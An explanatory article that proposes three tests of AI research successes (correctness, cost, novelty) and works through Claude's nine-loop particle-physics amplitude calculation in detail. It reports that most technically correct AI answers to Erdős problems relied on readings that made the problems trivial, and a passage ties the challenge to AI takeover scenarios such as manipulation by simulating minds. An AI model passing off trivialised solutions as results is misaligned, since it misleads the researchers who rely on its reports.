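# Hard Research Calculations as Tests of AI: What a Success Shows and What It Does Not

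## Three questions to ask when an AI solves a research problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work in mathematics and theoretical physics, and researchers increasingly test them on problems from their own research instead of exam questions. A challenge problem is a research problem that someone names in advance as such a test, often a calculation one step beyond published results.

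An AI that meets the challenge has produced a correct result that matters to specialists. It may also have stayed within a stated limit on money, computing and human time, and it may have used a procedure or idea that nobody had described before. These are separate findings, and each has its own question: the result question, the budget question and the method question. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) points out that a single criterion of success can hide real differences between results.

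Seven cases follow: a nine-loop particle-physics calculation by Anthropic's model Claude; a new method that people devised for calculating the same quantity; records in factoring large numbers; a set of unpublished physics problems; attempts, at a fixed price each, to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős; two papers that physicists wrote with AI; and faster algorithms for two classic computer science problems.

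The AI in these cases is a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematical arguments. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs code, reads the output and chooses its next step. At the most independent setting in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with agents, a researcher supplies a question and a plan, and the agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for a person.

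### Expert calculations

An expert calculation is one that specialists know how to set up but find long, costly or error-prone to finish. One example, done without AI, is calculating the magnetic strength of the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, gives this strength as a basic value plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The theory's rules turn each correction into a list of diagrams, and each diagram into an integral that a computer can evaluate.

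The fifth correction requires 12,672 diagrams. Aoyama, Kinoshita and Nio had combined the hardest 6,354 into 389 integrals. In *Revised and Improved Value of the QED Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2017), they recomputed these integrals and found a programming error in only one. Correcting it lowered their earlier total of 8.72 by about 1.25, almost four times the uncertainty they had stated.

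S. Volkov, working independently, got 6.79 in 2019, while the other team had about 7.6. A new calculation in *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution* (2024) left the gap at about five standard deviations, far too large to be chance. *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) then compared the two calculations diagram by diagram. No single integral was clearly off, but tiny differences in 98 of them were mostly in the same direction and added up. The team reran those 98 with more sampling points and got 6.80, in line with Volkov. The rerun took about 32 million core-hours, equivalent to a single processor core running for some 3,650 years.

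Both teams had a published procedure that gives the answer if someone carries it out correctly with enough computing power. The procedure was sound, but carrying it out was difficult.

An exam question, by contrast, comes with a reference answer that people worked out in advance, so marking the AI's answer is quick and easy. A calculation beyond the published record has no reference answer, so its result has to be checked some other way. Some tests fall between the two. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes FirstProof, ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and that they released with a deadline eight days later. Such a problem works as a test only once, because after the solution is on the internet, an AI with a search tool can look it up.

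At the other end are open problems that nobody has a method for solving. For an unproved conjecture, there may be no list of steps that would lead to a proof, however many computers one bought, so there is no sensible way to estimate the cost, as there is for an expert calculation. In August 2026 the physicist Matt von Hippel argued in 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* that specialists could in principle complete several of the major outstanding calculations in his old field with known methods and no new ideas, if they had far more computing power. The work in that field grows exponentially or faster with each step in precision. He therefore asked for an AI that could do one of these calculations, such as the nine-loop one, with the computers an ordinary academic can use.

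### The result question

The result question is whether the AI's output is correct and matters to specialists. Answering it requires checking the output and judging its importance, and different people usually do each.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, grade checks on a scale that is useful well beyond their field of information theory. The lowest grade for reasoning means that nobody has checked the whole argument. The higher grades are, in ascending order, a complete check by the people who developed the argument, a check by an outside expert, and a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Numerical work has a separate scale, on which ordinary computer arithmetic counts only as supporting evidence. A rigorous certificate needs exact arithmetic, strict error bounds or an exhaustive search, and it counts for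 more when somebody else reproduces it.

The two scales are separate because a theorem may rest on both a finite computation and an argument that reduces the theorem to that computation. If nobody has checked the reduction, even a perfect certificate for the computation leaves the theorem unproved. Tian and Narayanan therefore grade the whole result by its weakest indispensable part. The electron calculation had no such certificate, but a second physicist worked through the intermediate steps differently, and without that nobody would have looked for the bias in the 98 integrals.

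A correct answer can be worth very little. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an agent on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of the answers. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a reading of the wording that made the problem trivial. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these proportions are out of date, but it is still necessary to check whether a correct answer addresses the intended problem. A formal proof does not remove the need for this check, because a computer can also verify a proof of a trivial version.

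Feng and colleagues propose five levels of importance, from a result fit for a student exercise, through one that a research journal would publish, up to a landmark of its generation. They insist that only mathematicians expert in the problem's own area can assign the level. That makes the judgement slow and somewhat subjective, which seems unavoidable. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) notes that a system may produce a polished paper and working code on a question of no consequence.

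### The budget question

The budget question is whether the AI reached its output within a stated amount of money, computing and human time. Answering it requires a full record of what was used, and several entries in that record are easy to mix up.

Model cost is the money spent on running the AI model, and calculation cost is the money spent on the processors that run the calculation's code. In *Vibe physics*, an account of supervising Claude through a particle physics calculation, Schwartz (2026) lists 36 million tokens, which count toward model cost, and more than 40 hours of processor time, which count toward calculation cost. Neither figure covers the physicist's own time. The relative size of these costs varies enormously between problems. A proof in words may need almost no processors beyond those that run the model. In a calculation like the electron's, the calculation cost could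 far exceed the other costs, so a report that gives only the token cost may omit nearly all of the total.

Failed attempts belong in the account too. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form:

expected cost of one correct answer = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, a correct answer costs $20,000 on average, even though the successful attempt itself cost only $2,000. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. It also leaves out the expense of finding out which attempt succeeded, which can be larger for research problems. In the Erdős study, the agent worked through 700 problems in about a week and proposed 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians then took nearly two more weeks, until about 21 December, to do a rough first sort before specialists began reading the answers carefully. In *When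 Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) expects this to become common, with candidate results accumulating faster than anyone can validate them.

Human guidance is scientific help that people give the AI during the work, such as a hint, a correction or a choice of approach. It takes experts' time, so it belongs in the budget. It also complicates the question of method, because the decisive idea may have come from a person.

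### The method question

The method question is whether the AI used a procedure or idea that nobody had described before, which is independent of whether the answer is new. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, scores the novelty of the problem and of the method separately, each against the closest earlier work. Reaching a known number by a new method can be a greater achievement than reaching a new number by an old one. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post carried by Planet Musings (2026), recalls that Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman did some of the same calculations, and that Feynman is better known today partly because his methods were easy for others to use.

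To answer the method question, someone must compare the AI's procedure with the earlier literature, so the procedure has to be open to inspection. A correct number alone is not enough. One earlier description shows that the method is not new, but a search that finds none shows at most that it is probably new. In the Erdős study, nine of the 13 meaningful answers turned out to have solutions in the literature already. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered Erdős's question. Because a search can miss such solutions, Feng and colleagues call their count of new results an upper bound. They add that a model may reproduce something it absorbed in training without any sign of the source.

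Another question is what counts as new. According to *AutoResearch AI*, researchers have no agreed way to measure novelty, and current evaluations cannot reliably distinguish a real contribution from "sophisticated remixing". Most methods reuse older parts, so in practice a specialist has to identify which step, if any, is missing from earlier work, and others can then argue about that step.

If there is such a step, the next question is who supplied it. Tian and Narayanan distinguish between a model that answers a direct prompt, one that works in a long exchange with researchers, and one that runs inside an automated search. Feng and colleagues suggest publishing an "interaction card", a short table of what the people asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the full text of both. Readers can then see whether the new idea came before or after the human hint.

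### A calculation priced at $1 million

The three questions can have different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Specialists estimate that a certain calculation would cost $1 million by the known recipe, which takes 20 million core-hours at five cents each. The challenge sets a limit of $5,000. An AI finishes the job without human guidance for $2,000, including failed attempts, with $500 spent on the model and $1,500 on the calculation. Two independent checks confirm the number, which specialists have wanted for years. The answers to the result question and the budget question are both yes.

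A saving of 500 times may come from a new method, but it does not have to. If the AI found an algorithm that reaches the same number in far fewer steps, and the literature contains nothing like it, the answer to the method question is also yes.

But the AI may simply have programmed the known method better. On a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the computer scientist Charles Leiserson describes tuning a simple program that multiplies two tables of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers until its running time fell from about six hours to under half a second. He puts the gain at about 60,000 times, far larger than a gain of 500 times, but warns that most applications will not see one so large.

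Cheaper hardware is another possible explanation. The specialists may have based their estimate on old prices, or on ordinary processors when graphics chips would do the work for less money. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, summarising a paper by Leiserson's group, lists better software, new algorithms and more streamlined hardware as distinct ways to speed up computing. Historically, as MIT News reports, hardware has improved smoothly and algorithms in large but infrequent steps. A sudden 500-fold drop is therefore hard to attribute to hardware alone, unless the estimate was very old.

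Alternatively, the estimate may have been wrong, since nobody had done the calculation. The specialists may have extrapolated from smaller cases and overestimated how fast the work grows. In that case, the known recipe would have cost about $2,000 all along.

These explanations can also combine. Suppose the estimate was five times too high, computing had become four times cheaper, and the AI's code ran 25 times faster than the code the specialists had in mind. Together, these factors multiply to 500, which would explain the whole saving without any new idea. The answer to the method question would be yes only if there were a new algorithm. The line between an algorithm and clever programming is sometimes blurred, and specialists may disagree about, for instance, a program that saves time by storing intermediate results that the recipe computes repeatedly.

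Each of the other two answers can also change on its own. The AI could find a new algorithm and stay within the spending limit, but get the wrong number because it dropped a minus sign in the last step. Or it could find the same algorithm and get the right number, but only after $3 million of failed attempts, three times the price of the known method.

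## The nine-loop amplitude: what the challenge asked and why it looked out of reach

A scattering amplitude is a formula from which physicists compute how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. They calculate it as a series of corrections called loops, and each further loop makes the formula more precise and much harder to find. Lance Dixon's group had calculated one amplitude, for six particles in a simplified theory, to eight loops. In a talk at Lancefest, a conference in Dixon's honour at the University of Edinburgh in June 2026, Anastasia Volovich of Brown University called the ninth loop "a benchmark" for measuring any "AI takeover". In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on the same family of calculations, credits Volovich with the idea for his own challenge.

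### The wording of the challenge

Von Hippel posted the challenge on his blog, 4gravitons, on 7 August. He began by observing that experts often doubt AI until it reaches their own field. Go players, for instance, still thought their game too complex for computers after computers had mastered chess. He was willing to risk repeating their mistake because he thought scattering amplitudes were special. In his view, AI had so far done only student-level work in that field.

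After Claude met the challenge, von Hippel explained his reasons more fully in a guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). He writes that progress in mathematics comes from ideas, and that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. A surprising proof may therefore mean that the AI is very capable, or that people had overlooked something easy. Computation "felt more solid" to him because when specialists know the steps of a calculation and can see how fast the work grows, they have some idea in advance of what should be impossible on a given machine.

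The August post connects this to the dangers of AI. The worst scenarios often involve self-replicating nanobots designed with computer models of molecules, or manipulation that relies on simulating people's minds. Critics have replied that such simulations need more computing power than anyone has. If they are right, an AI could do these things only by finding a way around that limit. Von Hippel's challenge posed a small-scale version of this problem. It asked an AI to calculate the nine-loop amplitude, or to solve a problem of similar standing such as a seven-loop question about a theory of gravity, with only "the kinds of computer resources an academic has access to". Success would mean that "a computational limit everyone expected to be a problem doesn't actually matter".

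The challenge therefore specifies a result and, loosely, a budget. It gives no figure in dollars or core-hours, and it leaves open whether "computer resources" include those used to run the AI model. It does not require a new method, though von Hippel expected that one would be necessary. In the later post on 4gravitons, he explains that the problem had "a clear recipe", but that he thought the recipe needed so much computing that a solver would have to find a novel technique to avoid it. His expectation that a small budget would require a new method depends on the known recipe needing that much computing.

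The inference from amplitudes to nanobots is even weaker, because a shortcut through one calculation usually depends on that calculation's structure, and the theory von Hippel chose has far more structure than most.

### A simplified theory and its first hard amplitude

The theory is planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, a relative of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes the quarks and gluons inside protons. Besides the gluon, it contains four kinds of gluino and six kinds of scalar particle, which no one has observed. The 4 is the number of supersymmetries, which relate particles of different spin. "Planar" means that physicists take the number of colours, the charges that gluons carry, to be very large, whereas QCD has three. In that limit, only diagrams that can be drawn on a page without crossing lines matter.

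Arkani-Hamed, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Scattering in N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory*, call this theory the "hydrogen atom" of relativistic scattering. They believe it has an exact solution and point out that methods developed for it have helped make precise predictions for real colliders.

Symmetry already determines the amplitudes for four and five particles, up to some well-understood ingredients. To see why six is the first hard case, imagine laying the particles' momenta end to end. They form a closed polygon. Write x₁₃² for the squared distance between corners 1 and 3, and so on. The particles have no mass, so by relativity's measure of distance, neighbouring corners are zero apart. After physicists remove a known part of the amplitude, which includes some infinities, a symmetry of the theory allows the rest to depend only on ratios in which each corner appears as often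 above the line as below it. With four or five corners, no such ratio exists. With six corners there are three independent ones:

u = x₁₃² x₄₆² / (x₁₄² x₃₆²)

v = x₂₄² x₅₁² / (x₂₅² x₄₁²)

w = x₃₅² x₆₂² / (x₃₆² x₅₂²)

The six-particle amplitude is thus a function of three variables. It comes in two versions, which differ in how the particles spin relative to their motion. The eight-loop record is for the simpler version, called maximally helicity violating. Physicists had calculated the other to only six loops when *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020) reviewed the subject.

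### Weight and the symbol

The traditional way to find an amplitude is to draw Feynman diagrams and evaluate an integral for each, as in the electron calculation. The difficulty grows factorially with the number of loops. The first step, writing down what to integrate, is often easier than evaluating the integrals. Physicists have completed that step through twelve loops for four particles in this theory, according to Trnka (2026) in *Towards All-Loop Amplitudes From Negative Geometries*, a talk at Lancefest.

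When physicists can do the integrals for six particles, the answers are polylogarithms, which are functions built by repeated integration. The number of nested integrations is the function's weight. A logarithm has weight one, and the dilogarithm Li₂(x), the integral of −ln(1−x)/x, has weight two.

Each loop can raise the weight by at most two, roughly because one logarithm comes from particles with very little energy and another from particles that travel almost in parallel. In QCD, an answer with L loops mixes terms of different weights up to 2L. In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, every term has weight exactly 2L, so a nine-loop amplitude has weight 18. Dixon (2025), in *Another 8 loop form factor*, gives this known weight as a reason why calculations with many loops can be "relatively simple" in this theory.

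Written out in full, such functions become enormous, so physicists work with a compressed form, the symbol. They obtain it by differentiating repeatedly and recording what appears inside the logarithms. For the dilogarithm, the first step is

d Li₂(x) = −ln(1−x) d ln x

which gives x as the last letter. Differentiating the remaining logarithm gives 1−x as the letter before it. The symbol is therefore −(1−x)⊗x, a string of two letters with the coefficient −1, where ⊗ merely separates the letters. A function of weight 18 becomes a sum of 18-letter strings, each with its own coefficient. The symbol omits constants such as π² and the terms they multiply, and physicists have to restore these to get the full function.

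For the six-particle amplitude the alphabet has nine letters, which Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, list as

u, v, w, 1−u, 1−v, 1−w, y_u, y_v, y_w

The last three are more complicated expressions in u, v and w that contain a square root. A mirror reflection of the collision turns each of them into its inverse and leaves the other six unchanged.

### The bootstrap at one loop

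The bootstrap avoids the integrals. Physicists write down every function the answer could be, with an unknown number in front of each, and then eliminate those that break known rules. At one loop, the procedure fits on a page.

The weight is two, so the candidates are two-letter strings, and nine letters give 81 of them. The first rule is that the first letter must be u, v or w, because the amplitude can have certain singularities only at energies where real particles can appear. That leaves 27 strings.

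The next condition is integrability, which requires that differentiating a function by u and then by v give the same result as differentiating in the other order. Most sums of strings fail it and are not the symbol of any function. Nine independent combinations satisfy it. Six correspond to products of two logarithms, such as ln u · ln v, and three to the dilogarithms Li₂(1−1/u), Li₂(1−1/v) and Li₂(1−1/w).

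The Steinmann relations are less obvious. An amplitude can jump in value as the combined energy of a group of particles passes a threshold. For two groups that partly overlap, such as particles 1, 2, 3 and particles 2, 3, 4, one jump cannot follow the other. McLeod, Capuano and colleagues (2026), in *The Disordered Universe 2025*, trace such relations to causality and to the requirement that probabilities add up to one. The rule is easiest to apply after regrouping the letters as

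a = u/(vw), b = v/(uw), c = w/(uv)

Each of these involves only one group of three neighbouring particles, and the rule forbids any two different ones from appearing next to each other. This rules out the products ln a · ln b, ln b · ln c and ln a · ln c, leaving six candidates: three squared logarithms and the three dilogarithms.

The amplitude must also stay the same when u, v and w change places. Only two combinations do, the sum of the three squares and the sum of the three dilogarithms. Finally, supersymmetry restricts the last letter to u/(1−u), v/(1−v), w/(1−w) or one of the y letters. The squared logarithms end in a, b or c, so they fail. What remains is

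C × [Li₂(1−1/u) + Li₂(1−1/v) + Li₂(1−1/w)]

with a single unknown number C. The solver finds it by looking at a case with a known answer. If two neighbouring particles travel in parallel, for example, they act as one, and the six-particle amplitude reduces to the five-particle one. The comparison gives C = 1, and the calculation is complete without a single Feynman diagram.

### How the unknowns grow

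There are more candidates at higher loops, but the strategy stays the same. *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2014) calls it "very simple". The solver starts with the most general combination of functions, with unknown coefficients, and applies constraints until only one answer fits. Each constraint gives a set of linear equations for the coefficients.

There are 9²ᴸ raw strings at L loops, so at nine loops there are 9¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. A computer that listed a million strings a second would need more than 4,700 years to write them all down. The rules reduce the number drastically, as the counts Arkani-Hamed and colleagues published for one to six loops show.

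| Loops | Possible letter strings | Candidates after the first-letter, integrability and Steinmann rules | Candidates after symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 105 | 22 |
| 4 | 43,046,721 | 372 | 66 |
| 5 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,214 | 197 |
| 6 | 282,429,536,481 | about 3,692 | 567 |

The six-loop count is slightly uncertain. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2019), which covers the sixth and seventh loops, explains that some candidates may be acceptable as symbols but not as full functions. It also says that the number of unknowns roughly triples with each loop. If that continued, there would be about 100,000 candidates at nine loops, a number of unknowns that a computer can handle.

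Finding the candidates takes the most computation. Physicists build them one letter at a time, attaching each of the nine letters to every function of the previous weight and then solving equations to see which combinations are legitimate. When Dixon and Liu wrote, a complete set existed only through weight 11, far short of 18. For higher weights, physicists treat the two ends of the string separately, using the known functions for the front and a list of permitted endings for the back. At eight loops the string has 16 letters, so a front of 11 leaves an ending of five. Nine possible letters allow 59,049 such endings, but only 424 are independent under the rules. At nine loops the same front would leave an ending of seven.

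The limiting cases also become less effective. At both six and seven loops, one unknown remains undetermined by the high-energy limit and the first correction to the case of parallel particles. The second correction would help, but it is difficult to compute.

McLeod and colleagues call some of the rules "educated guesses". But there are many more equations than unknowns, so a false rule would very probably contradict the others and leave no solution. Finding a solution is therefore some evidence that the bootstrapped amplitude is correct, and agreement with limits that the solver did not use provides more.

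### From three loops to eight

Dixon's group went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*). The bootstrap had reached four loops by 2014, at least for the symbol, and seven by 2019.

Dixon and Liu obtained the eighth loop differently. They started from another quantity in the same theory, the three-particle form factor, which closely resembles the amplitude for three gluons to merge into a Higgs boson. The form factor is simpler than the six-particle amplitude, with two variables and six letters, and Dixon and three other colleagues had already bootstrapped it to eight loops. Physicists had also noticed a strange relationship between the two quantities, called antipodal duality. Reversing every string in the form factor's symbol and exchanging the letters according to a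 fixed dictionary gives the symbol of the six-particle amplitude. They had checked this through seven loops, the highest order at which they knew both.

The duality holds only on a two-dimensional surface inside the three-dimensional space of u, v and w. On that surface the three y letters equal 1 and vanish from the symbol, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Dixon and Liu therefore had to reverse the symbol and then restore the missing letters.

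The reversal was simple in principle, but the form factor's symbol has 1,671,656,292 terms, and they never wrote it out in one piece. As a check, they counted the terms again after the reversal and got the same number.

They restored the y letters using the rules for neighbouring letters. Solving for everything at once would have meant 236,175 unknowns, so they worked in layers, the largest with 58,128 unknowns. They solved that layer in modular arithmetic, which keeps the numbers small by storing only the remainder after division by a prime. They repeated the calculation with several primes to recover the exact fractions.

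Three unknowns remained. The amplitude's known behaviour when u, v and w all approach zero fixed two of them, but the third could not be fixed until the full function was considered. Restoring the terms that the symbol omits introduced another 53,033 unknowns, which the neighbour rules, symmetry and the parallel-particle limit reduced to 17. Further limits determined the rest.

This result relied on a duality that nobody had tested at eight loops, so the checks mattered more than usual. Dixon and Liu compared the finished amplitude with independent predictions for nearly parallel particles and for very high energies, and it matched them all. They took this as confirmation of the duality as well.

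The history also complicates von Hippel's idea of a computing limit, because people had already got past what looked like one, first with the bootstrap and then with the duality. Eight loops would have been hopeless with Feynman diagrams. *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024) compares the eight loops reached with the bootstrap to the two reached by traditional methods for the same quantity in QCD. A ninth loop by any method would go further still, and only a close look at the procedure could show whether it needed another idea like the bootstrap or the duality.

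### Why the ninth loop looked too hard

Doing the same at nine loops would first have required the nine-loop form factor, which nobody had published. *AI for amplitudes* (Pagès, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop at the University of Michigan, describes its size. Six letters form about 10¹⁴ strings of length 18, and about 30 billion of these have a nonzero coefficient, roughly 18 times the number of terms at eight loops. According to the slides, the trillions of data at eight loops and beyond make an ordinary linear solver "computationally impractical".

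Bootstrapping the six-particle amplitude directly would have avoided the form factor, but it would have meant working with all nine letters and three variables from the start. It would also have meant working without the duality, which had provided almost the whole answer on one surface.

*Transforming the Bootstrap* estimates that adding one loop increases the number of unknowns and the number of equations about fourfold each. The textbook method for solving linear equations takes time proportional to the cube of their number, so it would need 64 times the work. In practice, most of the coefficients in these equations are zero, and a good program can exploit that. Much also depends on how far the solver can compress the problem beforehand. Pagès was trying to build the symbol from the front and the back at once, which leaves a 1,251 by 809 table of unknown entries to connect the two, about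 a million unknowns instead of 30 billion.

The ninth loop was plainly difficult, but how difficult was uncertain. Neither von Hippel's challenge nor Pagès's slides estimated how much money or processor time the calculation would take. Von Hippel had good grounds for expecting it to be expensive, since he knew the method and had seen the work multiply with each loop. But he was extrapolating, and a clever compression or a careful program could make his expectation badly wrong.

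### Earlier attempts with transformers

AI had been part of this research for some time before the challenge. For *Transforming the Bootstrap*, a team that included Dixon had tried transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. These networks were small and trained only on amplitudes. They received a string of letters and had to produce its coefficient, much as a translation program receives a sentence in one language and produces it in another.

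According to Pagès's summary, the team trained a network on about 4.8 million strings from the six-loop form factor and tested it on 100,000 others. The network got more than 98% of the coefficients right, and 99.3% after longer training. It learned in two phases, first the size of each coefficient and then its sign.

An accuracy of 99.3% is impressive, but at nine loops it would leave about 200 million of the 30 billion coefficients wrong. The linear relations can expose wrong guesses, so Pagès proposed using AI to suggest candidate solutions that could then be checked exactly. A more basic problem is that this network was trained on some six-loop coefficients to predict others, and there was no solved nine-loop symbol to train on. The team therefore also trained networks to predict a six-loop coefficient from related five-loop ones.

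Their experiments led people to look for patterns by hand, and some of these hold for any number of loops. One concerns the string that consists of the letter a repeated, with a single f at the end. (In the form factor's alphabet, these letters stand for expressions in its own variables.) From one loop upwards, its coefficients run −2, 16, −384, 15,360, −860,160. The researchers identified the sequence with the help of an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and it follows the formula

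(−1)ᴸ × 2³ᴸ⁻² × (2L−3)!!

where the double exclamation mark means multiplying every second number, as in 7!! = 7 × 5 × 3 × 1. For nine loops the formula gives about −6.8 × 10¹³. People could thus write down a few of the 30 billion coefficients before anyone had done the calculation.

A more recent approach combines such relations with a neural network. In *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, Velie, Jha and colleagues (2026) start with a small share of the coefficients and use exact linear relations to deduce as many others as they can. When they can deduce no more, they use a transformer to guess the value of one more coefficient, and the program works out what follows. If the value contradicts a relation, the program discards it and tries another.

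They tested this on the five-loop form factor, in a compressed version with 12,543 strings. Starting from 5% of the coefficients, the program recovered the rest, and the result agreed with the published answer up to a relabelling of the letters that the theory's symmetry allows. The earlier transformer had needed 97% of the symbol for training at six loops. But the 5% came from a known answer. At nine loops, the starting coefficients would have to come from formulas like the one above, which cover only a small part of the symbol. Velie and colleagues submitted their work on 19 September 2026, six days before Anthropic announced Claude's result. In a note added afterwards, they write that their approach uses much less computing power but that they have yet to demonstrate it at nine loops.

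## Claude's nine-loop calculation of September 2026

Anthropic announced on 25 September 2026 that Claude had calculated the nine-loop amplitude. Von Hippel had posted his challenge on 7 August, and by the end of that month two physicists at Anthropic had told him that Claude had met it. In June, *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) had put the record for this amplitude at eight loops.

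The result is for the simpler of the two six-particle amplitudes, the maximally helicity violating one. Claude found the full function, including the constants that a symbol omits, while a group in Beijing found the symbols of both amplitudes at about the same time (韩, 2026, *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*).

### One prompt and several days of work

The physicists used Claude Science, a system for researchers, with Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's strongest public model. *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), by 新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, describes the run in detail. According to this account, the opening prompt stated the problem, which was to calculate the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops, but named no method.

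In a later message, the researcher said they were going to bed and would be away for several hours. They told Claude to keep calculating unless someone stopped it, and to report its progress every four to six hours. Claude then worked for several days with almost no supervision.

The claim that Claude needed only one prompt is therefore slightly too strong. But neither message contains a hint, a correction or a choice of approach, the kinds of help that count as human guidance. If the other messages are similar, Claude chose the approach, wrote the code and got past the obstacles without scientific help.

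### The direct route and the form-factor route

Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. The direct way was the bootstrap, in which the solver eliminates candidate functions of u, v and w until only one is left. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues had used this method in 2019 for six and seven loops. Claude programmed the bootstrap in Python with SymPy, a free library for algebra.

Much of the material for such a calculation was already public. *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, a web page from SLAC, the laboratory where Dixon works, has computer-readable files from the papers on six, seven and eight loops. They include a complete set of candidate functions through weight 11, which takes up only 80 megabytes.

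The files are small because physicists do not write the functions out. They store a function's differential, which involves only functions of the next lower weight, together with the function's value at the point where u, v and w all equal 1. One of the dilogarithms from the one-loop amplitude shows how this works. Its differential is

d Li₂(1−1/u) = ln u · d ln((1−u)/u)

This determines the function up to a constant, and the constant follows from the function being 0 at u = 1. Repeating the procedure weight by weight gives the whole function, including everything the symbol omits.

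The form-factor route followed the method that Dixon and Liu had used for eight loops. Claude had to find the nine-loop form factor, then use antipodal duality to convert it into the amplitude. It turned the problem into a huge set of linear equations and solved them in whole numbers, so no rounding errors could build up. This method did not require Claude to evaluate any Feynman integrals.

The first obstacle was memory. Extending the older procedure to nine loops gave 1.85 million unknowns. A square table with a row and a column for each would take about 27 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Storing only the nonzero entries takes much less, because most are zero, but 新智元 reports that the system still did not fit. Claude then reduced it to 76,000 unknowns by using the duality to guess part of the answer in advance and symmetry to remove repetition. The full table for these would take about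 46 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large workstation.

The remaining constraints left a single solution. After the conversion, the amplitude's symbol had more than 30 billion terms on the two-dimensional surface where the duality holds, which is consistent with Pagès's figure for the form factor.

### What the run cost

The published figures range from $100 to a few thousand dollars because they cover different things.

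| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $100 | Processors for the direct route's Python code, equivalent to 96 CPUs for a week |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | One route, with the model and the processors together |
| A few thousand dollars | Both routes |

These are the prices an ordinary customer would pay. Von Hippel's round figure on 4gravitons, "$1,000 or so", fits the price of one route at the lower end of the range.

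The calculation for the direct route cost $100. Subtracting that from the route's total leaves $900 to $1,900 for the language model, or 90% to 95% of the total, which agrees with von Hippel's statement that the model accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost. The two routes together would have cost $2,000 to $4,000.

The $100 figure assumes very cheap processors. Running 96 of them for a week takes 16,128 processor-hours, which works out to about 0.6 cents each. At five cents an hour, the rate in the earlier example of a $1 million calculation, the same work would cost about $800, and the model's share of the total would fall to between 50% and 70%. The claim that nearly all the money went on the model therefore depends on the price of processors. The calculation was small at either price, since the electron team used about 2,000 times as many processor-hours to rerun its 98 integrals.

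### What the checks could catch

张 reports that the two routes agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. This number probably isn't comparable to the 30 billion figure, because physicists usually work with a compressed form of the amplitude that has far fewer coefficients than the written-out symbol.

If Claude had dropped a minus sign in one equation of the direct route, the equations would most likely have had no solution. If they had still had a solution, it would almost certainly have differed from the result of the form-factor route, which starts with six letters instead of nine and uses different equations. Comparing the two results would also expose a lost block of terms or a mistyped letter. The comparison also tests antipodal duality at nine loops, provided that the direct route did not rely on it.

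Linear relations let a few coefficients determine many others, so the coefficients do not provide 100,000 separate tests. But these relations also tend to spread a mistake in one place to many coefficients, which makes it hard to miss.

In the form-factor route, Claude also repeated the calculation with several large primes, as Dixon and Liu had done, and had to reconstruct each fraction from its remainders. The fraction 1/3, for example, appears as 5 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, and as 4 modulo 11, because 3 × 4 = 12 does too. A wrongly reconstructed fraction almost always gives the wrong remainder for a new large prime. Checking against a new prime therefore catches arithmetic slips, but it cannot catch a wrong equation, because the equation is equally wrong for every prime.

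### What agreement could miss

Claude's two routes could have agreed and both been wrong if Claude had taken the same wrong number or convention from the literature for both. Both routes follow papers by overlapping groups of physicists, and both may need outside information to determine the last few unknowns, as Caron-Huot and colleagues did beyond five loops.

The same model also wrote both programs, so one misunderstanding could have affected both. Schwartz found shared errors even among different models. He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work and usually took agreement among the three as a good sign, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms. None seemed able to apply a standard convention for removing infinities, and none could resolve a stray log(4π).

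Antipodal duality relates symbols, which omit terms such as those multiplied by π². Comparing symbols also cannot reveal a mistake in those terms, so Claude's claim to have the full function needs other evidence as well.

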